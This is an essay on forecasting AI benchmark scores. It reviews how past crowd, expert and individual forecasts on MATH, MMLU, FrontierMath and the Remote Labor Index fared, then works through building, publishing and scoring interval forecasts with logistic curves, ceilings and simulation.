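The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The other two results were plausible but near the edges of the forecast distributions. Progress on the altered images was slower than expected.

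For MATH, the crowd's forecasts for the four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. In logits, this is close to a straight line rising by 0.67 a year. The forecasters were in effect predicting logistic growth, which was sensible, but their growth rate was far too low. By June 2022 the record had risen by 2.6 logits, about four times the gain they expected. There was already a precedent for such a rise on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had gone from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year.

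The crowd was also overconfident. Its range for 2025 was only about 40% to 60%, which implied that it could predict four years of growth in logits to within about 15%. Nobody could have been that precise, because researchers had tried very few models on the benchmark.

Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation of some forecasts, which partly explains the misses. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who answered these questions, later estimated a 40% chance that the cap was why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval. But he had not reached the cap on MATH, and he thought the result of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if the software had let him enter any forecast he wanted.

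Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, who could draw any distribution they liked. They gave about a one-in-four chance that the record would be above 50.3% by 2026, but a model reached that score in June 2022. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a similar question, and the best score at the start of 2025 was 94.8%. The crowd's last forecast was 95%, but people could update it until the question closed, so its accuracy is not evidence of foresight.

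The June 2022 result depended on a single model, Google's Minerva. According to Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Google published the score on the exact day the contest had asked about. One day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A forecast for a fixed date can turn out too high or too low depending on whether the date falls before or after a jump, so one result is weak evidence of whether the forecaster's trend was right. The crowd was clearly wrong, however, to give almost no probability to a jump of this size.

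### Better forecasts from higher scores

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his forecasts for June 2023. Scores reached 69.6% on MATH, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had another month of information, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Their July median had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

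Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the forecasts were also easier to make. MATH now started from 50%, and the record rose by only 0.8 logits over the year, less than a third of the previous rise. Because a model already solved half of the problems, forecasters could also consider specific ways to improve it. Steinhardt had listed several, such as better prompting and more training on mathematics, and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total. He later put the actual gain at 18 points. He had overlooked that new models would train on more data, and that a record-breaking model could still be worse than its predecessor in some respect.

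How a forecast turned out also depended on the exact rules. The paper that set the 2023 record also described a method that added about ten points but used training data that broke the contest's rules. Weeks later GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool for running code, and readers disagreed about whether such a score should count.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in the subjects of the questions and others "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva scored that summer. They raised their forecasts in the second round but stayed too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities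 that the two groups assigned to the eventual outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome with a probability of 9% is not very surprising on its own, but four such outcomes in the same direction suggest that the superforecasters' medians were too low. However, the four are not independent, because better language models produced all of them.

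The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, which covered subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. Individual participants did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change would have failed badly on a benchmark where models scored 3%. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend-extending algorithm either.

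A later panel made a similar error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the record on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems. The problems change over time, so later models could score lower on newer sets, but the record used to settle the 2030 question can no longer be below 33%.

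### FrontierMath before and after o3

The best-known accurate forecast from a near-floor score is less impressive than it looks. In a survey, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group leaned towards fast progress. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results. The last two columns of this table give the forecast and actual gains in logits.

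| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it.

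More than three quarters of the year's gain in logits came with o3, within weeks of the 2% score. People who answered late therefore had a much easier question, but they still overestimated the remaining growth. One reason may be that o3's 24% score came from OpenAI's own test. The answer to the forecasting question depended on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's highest score was 18.7%.

Forecasters had given reasons for some of the other predictions that proved wrong. On Cybench, many expected AI developers to withhold high scores, which would draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. Epoch AI finds that argument reasonable and is unsure why the record stopped at 81%. Faulty problems are unlikely to be the reason, since separate estimates put their share at 5% to 10%.

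### Intervals that were too narrow

In the second round of the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost identical to Steinhardt's 80.7%. Their 95th percentile was 95%, and his was 97.5%. A 95th percentile should leave a 5% chance of a higher result. By August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, with another year of evidence, put that chance at 15% for the experts' figure and 7% for Steinhardt's. The experts' medians were as good as his, but their intervals left too little room for fast progress. Steinhardt attributes his wider interval to practice.

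In the 2025 survey, people could add 80% intervals to their forecasts. Those intervals contained the result 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench (a test of machine-learning research), 86% on OSWorld, 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, very close to the intended 80%. Only 58% of the intervals for the combined revenue of three AI companies contained the result, and the median forecast was about half the true figure.

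This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than several hundred intervals would suggest. The 132 intervals for FrontierMath, for example, all concern one result, so the benchmarks provide at most five tests of calibration. On each benchmark question, fewer than two in five respondents gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

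Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. She entered her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement and overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, the only one where the starting score was a few percent.

In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, was whatever score would correspond to 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which then stood at 154. She estimated that 169 would mean about 85% on the easier tiers, so it presumably implied less on Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September, which makes the forecast look too low. But by then Epoch AI had corrected or removed the faulty problems, which could have held scores down on the old version.

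Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she forecast a higher number because growth might have sped up. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

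By late November, the longest time horizon METR had reported for public models was 27 hours, close to Cotra's January median and far below her revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to harder tasks by then, while Cotra's revision was about the kind of software tasks in the older set. Still, the estimate that prompted her revision had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is weak grounds for multiplying a median by four. She also had other evidence, such as agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, but she noted that those tasks were unusually well specified.

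Her January forecasts also included ten concrete milestones. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of happening during 2026 and five harder ones about 20%. In August she reviewed all ten:

- Of the five likely milestones, models had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the year's Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably also produced a simple visual novel. A coherent four-minute video seemed close, and she could not tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party.
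- Of the five unlikely ones, she thought models had met the mathematical one, a publishable research paper, in spirit. They were strong enough at the mathematics, but it was unclear whether they could write the paper unaided. The other four, including planning a wedding, had not happened.

She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI, so the faster pace may not apply to work that is harder to specify.

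### The Remote Labor Index in June 2026

On 16 June 2026, when the record score on RLI was 4.17%, the trade magazine Human Resources Director published an interview with Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a research lead at Scale AI who had worked on the benchmark. She said of future progress, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*). Within three weeks, the Center for AI Safety published a record of 15.8% and described the rate as "rapidly increasing".

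The remark had no number or date, so nobody can score it as a forecast. Sehwag also spoke of the record "after six months", which suggests the interview took place some weeks before the article appeared. The July tests also used a better setup. But her reasoning, that scores had started very low and stayed there, is a common mistake. The record had not moved since February partly because the newest models had no published RLI scores. Claude Opus 4.8, which later scored 8.3%, was already available at the start of June. A forecaster should check which models are still untested before treating a flat record as a plateau.

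A simple extrapolation would also have been too low. A logistic curve through the October and February records gives 8.8% for 6 July, or 21 projects instead of the actual 38. However, those two records are based on only 6 and 10 successes, and that sampling error alone gives the forecast an 80% range of about 2.5% to 26%. A record can't fall, so the lower end should be 4.2%. The actual score was well inside this range, even though the forecast used no information about the new models or the new setup.

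### Do forecasters always expect too little?

The forecasts that were too high disprove the simplest version of this claim. They include the 2021 forecast for altered CIFAR-10 images, the survey's median for SWE-bench Verified, the FrontierMath forecasts made after o3, and most of Cotra's forecasts for 2025. Some individual predictions were far too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which did not happen.

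Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about AI, but they were too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. For 2024, superforecasters expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. This quantity also started near zero, but it stayed there. Forecasters who conclude from MATH that every low starting point leads to rapid growth would make the same mistake.

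Benchmark forecasts that started from a few percent were too low when made before a jump in scores, as with MATH and with FrontierMath before o3. Forecasts made just after a jump tended to be too high, as with FrontierMath after o3 and perhaps Cotra's revised time horizon. People seem to underestimate how likely a jump is and then, after one happens, expect another within months. Forecasts that started from mid-range scores erred in both directions. The statistical forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, which started from 33% and 62%, did so on a single benchmark.

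### How few cases there are

Very few of these forecasts were made when scores were only a few percent. The clear cases are MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath before o3, and LiveCodeBench Pro is probably a third. RLI would be a fourth if a remark in an interview counted as a forecast. The Hypermind crowd, Samotsvety and the superforecasters' first round all failed to anticipate the arrival of Minerva, so their misses are not three separate failures.

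Progress was faster than forecast in all four cases. If forecasts were equally likely to err in either direction, all four would be underestimates by chance one time in sixteen, and all four would err in the same direction one time in eight. People are also more likely to write about a forecast that was badly wrong than about a benchmark that stayed at 3% as predicted.

A fairer test would select the questions before looking at the answers. One larger collection is the 111 questions about AI that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Someone could score the forecasts on only those questions where AI performance started out very low.

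Until then, forecasters should be careful about raising their forecasts to correct for past pessimism. A forecast based on the typical pace of earlier benchmarks already includes many of the jumps that surprised people, so the correction would count them twice. It makes more sense for a forecast based on intuition or on a short, flat series of scores, because most of the forecasts that were too low were made that way.

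## Stating the forecast as an interval

Several past forecasts failed because their intervals were too narrow, even when the medians were reasonable. A published forecast should therefore give quantiles as well as a best guess. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the result has a 10% chance of falling below, and an 80% prediction interval usually runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.

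To build the interval, a forecaster first decides exactly which published score will settle the question. They then convert comparable past scores to logits, extend the trend to the target date, and widen the interval to allow for what the past scores can't show.

### What the interval has to cover

A benchmark result can differ from the central forecast for at least five reasons:

- Sampling error: the past scores are based on few successes and could easily have been higher or lower.
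- The growth rate: a slope drawn through uncertain scores is itself uncertain, and the error grows with the distance to the target date.
- The curve and its ceiling: low scores fit many curves that later separate.
- Elicitation and grading: testers may change the scaffold, the budget or the judges.
- Breaks in the trend: a new kind of model can speed progress up, and other events can hold it back.

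Breaks can have causes other than the models' abilities. For example, a model can't set a record while testers are unable to use it. *AISN #76*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it after a US government directive on 12 June, and restored it on 1 July. In late June OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

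The interval that statistical software prints around a fitted curve covers only sampling error and uncertainty in the growth rate. The software calculates how far the curve would have moved if chance had produced slightly different scores. The calculation assumes that the formula is right and that future progress will follow the same curve.

Pimpale and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times, refitted the forecast curve each time, and recorded when it reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Every curve had a ceiling of 100%, so the resulting spread of dates leaves out the possibility of a lower ceiling.

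Sandberg and colleagues call the confidence that comes from choosing a single family of curves "spurious certainty". One of their examples is peak oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since kept predicting an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to believe in a ceiling, but still placed the peak too early.

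Excluding a source of uncertainty is sometimes better than widening the interval to cover it. For example, replacing RLI's human judges with the automated judge its makers tested in July would more than double the newest models' scores. A forecaster can exclude that possibility by specifying that only human-judged scores count.

### The Remote Labor Index in July 2027

Suppose a forecaster in July 2026 wants to predict the RLI record a year later. The record was 6 projects out of 240 on 28 October 2025 and 38 out of 240 on 6 July 2026. In logits, it rose from −3.664 to −1.671, or by 1.993 in 251 days. At the same pace, the next 365 days add:

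1.993 × 365/251 = 2.898

This takes the logit to 1.227, or a score of 77%. The forecast would rise to 79% if the update came on 1 July, the date given in DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), an automatically generated news item.

Sampling error comes next. If r is the length of the forecast period divided by the length of the past period, here 365/251 or 1.454, the forecast equals (1 + r) times the later logit minus r times the earlier one. Its standard error is:

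√((1 + r)² s₂² + r² s₁²)

Here s₁ = 0.413 is the standard error of the earlier logit, and s₂ = 0.177 is that of the later one. The result is 0.741. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors either way, so it runs from 0.277 to 2.178 in logits, or from 57% to 90%.

That interval assumes that the pace of the past eight months will continue, which other benchmarks give good reason to doubt. The pace on Humanity's Last Exam fell to about a third of what it had been after the record passed 50%, and progress on MATH slowed by a similar amount after Minerva. A simple way to allow for this is to let the future slope vary around the past slope, with a standard deviation of half the past slope. The pace then has about a 9% chance of falling to a third or less and about a 2% chance of more than doubling.

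Half of 2.898 is 1.449. Combining this with the sampling error of 0.741 gives √(0.741² + 1.449²) = 1.628, which widens the 80% interval to 30%–96%. Possible changes of pace now account for 79% of the variance.

The figure of one half is a judgement and may be too small. The pace in robotics rose about tenfold in June 2026, which is practically impossible under this normal distribution. Sandberg and colleagues note that people have blamed several large financial losses on the use of normal distributions where extreme events were more common than a normal distribution implies. A distribution with heavier tails would better suit a forecaster who expects a new kind of model or a long halt in releases.

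### Mixing in lower ceilings

Curves with lower ceilings pass through the same two scores but give lower forecasts. Each row of this table includes sampling error and the same allowance for changes in pace.

| Ceiling | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 77% | 96% | 77% |
| 80% | 29% | 66% | 78% | 74% |
| 60% | 27% | 53% | 59% | 60% |

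To combine them, the forecaster gives each ceiling a probability. Most of the probability should go to the 100% ceiling, because no group of RLI projects is known to be impossible for future models. But the lower ceilings should get some, since projects such as playtesting a real-time game needed abilities that models lacked in July. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% seem reasonable.

The combined forecast has a median of 70% and an 80% interval of 29% to 95%. The lower ceilings reduce the median by seven points but hardly change the ends of the interval. The lower end depends mostly on the possibility of a slowdown, which would keep the score far below any of these ceilings. The upper end depends on the 70% chance that the ceiling is 100%.

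A common mistake is to average the three upper ends, which here would give 89% instead of 95%. The forecaster has to mix the whole distributions and then find the quantiles of the mixture.

The weights matter more for the median than for the interval. With weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, the median falls to 59%, while the interval is still 29% to 91%. Changing the shape of the curve has a similar effect. With a ceiling of 100%, a probit curve through the same two scores gives a forecast of 65%, and a Gompertz curve gives 51%. The weight on lower ceilings can therefore also represent the chance that progress follows one of these slower curves.

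This mixture shouldn't include an exponential curve. *AISN #76* fairly describes past RLI scores as following an exponential trend, but extending that trend to July 2027 gives a score of 232%, which is impossible because the maximum is 100%.

### The same forecast as a simulation

A short simulation gives the same answer and is easier to adapt than the formulas:

1. Pick a ceiling L, which is 100% with probability 0.7, 80% with probability 0.2 and 60% with probability 0.1.
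2. Draw a true success rate for October 2025 from the distribution Beta(6.5, 234.5) and one for July 2026 from Beta(38.5, 202.5). These are the Jeffreys distributions for 6 and 38 successes.
3. Convert each rate y to u = ln(y/(L − y)), and divide the rise in u by 251 to get a slope per day.
4. Add a random change of pace to the slope. Draw it from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half the slope through the published scores.
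5. Extend the line from the July value to the target date, and convert the result back with y = L/(1 + e^(−u)).
6. If the result is below the existing record of 15.8%, replace it with 15.8%, because a record can't fall.
7. Repeat all of this 100,000 times and sort the results. The 10,000th, 50,000th and 90,000th are the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.

The forecaster can alter one step and see how much the answer changes. In this forecast, the size of the random change in step 4 has the most influence.

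### A distribution for the date of reaching 50%

Each run of the simulation also gives a date on which its line crosses 50%. The share of runs that have crossed by a given day is the forecast probability of reaching 50% by then.

| Date | Chance that the trend has reached 50% | Chance that it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 33% | 67% |
| 31 March 2027 | 61% | 39% |
| 6 July 2027 | 75% | 25% |
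| 31 December 2027 | 85% | 15% |
| 31 December 2028 | 91% | 9% |

The median is mid-February 2027. The 80% interval runs from early November 2026 to late August 2028, about three months before the median and eighteen months after it. The later side is longer because a slope half as steep doubles the wait, while a slope twice as steep only halves it. A symmetric range such as "February 2027, give or take nine months" would start before the forecast was made.

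In about 3% of the runs, the slope is zero or negative and the line never reaches 50%. Those runs have no crossing date, so the average date is undefined. Dropping them and averaging the rest would make the forecast too early. The median date and the probability of crossing by a given date don't have this problem, as long as the forecaster keeps the runs that never cross in the total.

The table describes the trend, but the published record rises only when somebody tests a new model. New RLI records came 100, 151 and 126 days apart, about every four months. If the trend crosses 50% at a random point between updates, a published score of 50% will follow about two months later on average. This delay moves the median date for that score to mid-April 2027.

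The delay affects forecasts of the score as well. On 6 July 2027, the leaderboard will on average show a record about two months old. Moving the target date back by two months lowers the median from 70% to 61%. The effect of each addition is as follows:

| What the forecast for 6 July 2027 includes | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 57% | 77% | 90% |
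| Changes of pace as well | 30% | 77% | 96% |
| Lower ceilings as well | 29% | 70% | 95% |
| Publication delay as well | 26% | 61% | 90% |

With all of these included, the chance of a published score of at least 50% by that date is about two thirds.

### A backtest from February 2026

The same method can be tried at an earlier date, when the record was 4.17%, or 10 projects. A forecaster who treated the gap from February to July as equal to the gap from October to February would have projected 6.9% for July. Sampling error alone would have given an 80% interval of 2.7% to 16.5%. The actual score of 15.8% was just inside the upper end, at the 89th percentile of the forecast.

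But the gaps were unequal, since Opus 4.6 came out 100 days after RLI's launch and the July update followed 151 days later. The correct dates give the median of 8.8% and the interval of about 2.5% to 26% that appeared in the comparison with the June 2026 interview. The result is then at the 74th percentile, well inside the interval. Dating the February record to the 13th, when Brand and Burnham reported it, gives a median of 8.0% and an interval of 2.6% to 22%. An error of a few weeks in the dates can change whether a forecast looks poor or good.

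Adding the allowance for changes of pace would have widened the interval only to 2.3%–28%. In February, the scores were based on so few successes that sampling error outweighed the other sources of error, but by July it accounted for only about a fifth of the variance. Forecasters who allow only for sampling error will tend to be well calibrated at first and then overconfident as the number of successes grows.

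The method may also have succeeded partly by luck. The July tests used a better setup, which could have raised scores to as much as double what they would have been. If it doubled them, Fable 5 would have completed about 19 projects under the old setup, or 8%, which is almost exactly the median forecast. The forecast would then have been accurate about the models but would have missed the effect of the new setup, because it ignored testing conditions.

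A single backtest can show that a method gives absurd answers, but it is weak evidence that a method is good. Suppose a method's "80%" intervals might contain 80% of results or only 50%. One result inside the interval multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by only 1.6. It would take about 36 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true figure is 60% instead of 80%. A single benchmark can't supply that many independent forecasts, because its successive records share the same tasks and often the same developers.

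### Scoring an interval

The most familiar check is coverage, the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster aiming for 80% coverage could hit it exactly, without making any useful forecasts, by giving an interval of 0% to 100% for four questions out of five and an impossible interval for the fifth.

The quantile loss, or pinball loss, also takes account of distance. For a quantile q at level τ (0.1 for the 10% quantile) and a result y, the loss is:

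τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

A result one point above the 90% quantile adds 0.9 to the loss, while a result one point below it adds only 0.1. Because of this imbalance, forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating the quantiles they believe.

The interval score does the same for a whole interval. It equals the width plus a penalty for missing. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten points for every point by which the result falls outside. The weighted interval score combines several intervals with the median m:

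(½|y − m| + sum of (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ) / (K + ½)

K is the number of intervals, and αₖ is the probability left outside interval k, so αₖ is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Lower scores are better. Epidemiologists used this score to compare COVID-19 forecasts, which typically came as sets of quantiles.

The RLI score from November 2026 provides an example. The July mixture gives a median of 33% for 9 November, with an 80% interval of 19% to 51%. The published score was 41.3%. The median missed by 8.3 points and the interval was 32 points wide, so the weighted interval score is:

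(½ × 8.3 + 0.1 × 32) / 1.5 = 4.9

| Forecast for 9 November 2026 | 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | Score if the result is 41.3% | Score if the result is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 19%, 33%, 51% | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Logistic with sampling error only | 25%, 34%, 44% | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Logistic with a very narrow interval | 30%, 34%, 38% | 5.2 | 11.9 |
| Logistic with no interval | 34% | 7.3 | 14.0 |

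The logistic with only sampling error beat the mixture because its interval was narrower and still contained the result. If Fable 5.2 had scored 20%, the mixture would have easily beaten the logistic. One score isn't enough to tell which forecast was better calibrated. The comparison is also an illustration rather than a test, because nobody fixed the mixture's weights in July.

The continuous ranked probability score uses the whole distribution instead of a few quantiles. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, the score is:

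∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

The term in square brackets is 1 when x is at or above the actual result and 0 otherwise. The weighted interval score approaches this score as the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows. For a forecast with no uncertainty, both scores equal the absolute error, so either can be used to compare an interval fairly with a single number.

Forecasters should decide in advance whether to score in percentage points or logits. Logits suit low scores better, because missing a doubling near zero adds very little error in percentage points. In logits, the February forecast with the correct dates has a continuous ranked probability score of 0.41, compared with 0.67 for a prediction of 8.8% with no interval.

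### What to publish

The resolution rule, which states how the question will be settled, should come first. Without a precise rule, two people can look at the same result and disagree about who was right. The July record was first published as 16.1% and later became 15.8%, so a question about reaching 16% could have been answered either way. RLI also has two official leaderboards, one kept by the Center for AI Safety and one by Scale Labs, and they may not always update at the same time.

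The choice of metric can matter even more. On OSWorld 2.0, Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score depended on the scaffold, so Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the scaffold as part of the score. Even rounding can determine how a forecasting question resolves. OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's FrontierMath Tier 4 result as 98% in the text but 97.6% in the tables.

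A complete forecast contains:

- The resolution rule: the benchmark version, metric, leaderboard, accepted scaffolds and judges, and what happens if the benchmark closes or changes.
- The data used, with counts and dates, and the last day on which new information could enter.
- At least the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, without forcing them to be symmetric.
- The curves and ceilings, and the weight on each.
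- Any adjustment made by judgement, with the forecast before and after it.
- The new score that would lead the forecaster to revise the forecast.

A forecast should use only the data available by its cut-off date. On 6 July 2026, the only figure available was the early one of 35 successes on 218 projects. Using that figure would have raised the median here by less than a point, but the difference could be large on a smaller benchmark.

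Forecasters can often make a vague forecast precise with little work. Clark expects scores on OSWorld 2.0 to rise as they did on the original OSWorld, where they went from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026. The same rise in logits would take complete success on OSWorld 2.0 from 20.6% to about 64% by June 2027. This gives a checkable median, but the forecast still needs an interval.

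A bad statement of the RLI forecast would be:

> At the current pace, AI will be able to do 77% of freelance work by mid-2027, give or take 17 points.

This forecast equates a benchmark with the whole freelance market and gives neither a source nor an exact date for the result. Its range has no stated probability and reflects only sampling error. The range is also symmetric, although the score could fall much further below 77% than it could rise above it.

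A good statement takes longer:

The median forecast for the highest automation rate on Scale Labs' Remote Labor Index leaderboard on 6 July 2027 is 61%, with an 80% prediction interval of 26% to 90% and a 67% chance of at least 50%. Only human-judged scores on the current 240 projects count, with any scaffold and budget that Scale Labs accepts, and the forecast is void if the leaderboard closes or changes its projects before that date. The forecast uses data available on 31 July 2026, which show 6 successes in October 2025 and 38 in July 2026. It combines logistic curves with ceilings of 100%, 80% and 60%, weighted 70%, 20% and 10% respectively, and lets the future pace vary with a standard deviation of half the past pace. Allowing for publication delay lowered the median from 70% to 61%. If a new leading model scores below 19% or above 51% in early November 2026, the assumptions about pace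 will need revising.

The November score of 41.3% was inside that range, so it gave no reason to abandon the assumptions. It still changes the forecast if Anthropic's test conditions matched those of the leaderboard. Refitting the trend through the October 2025 and November 2026 scores, with the same allowances, gives a median of 72% for July 2027 and an 80% interval of 52% to 89%. The upper end has hardly moved, but the lower end has doubled because the record score has already made much of the expected rise and the pace has less time to change.

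The new score was about equally likely under ceilings of 60%, 80% and 100%, so the weights on those ceilings should stay as they were. Only official scores count under the rule in the good statement, and Scale Labs had not listed Fable 5.2 in its July update. Until it publishes a result for that model or a better one, the official record remains 15.8%.
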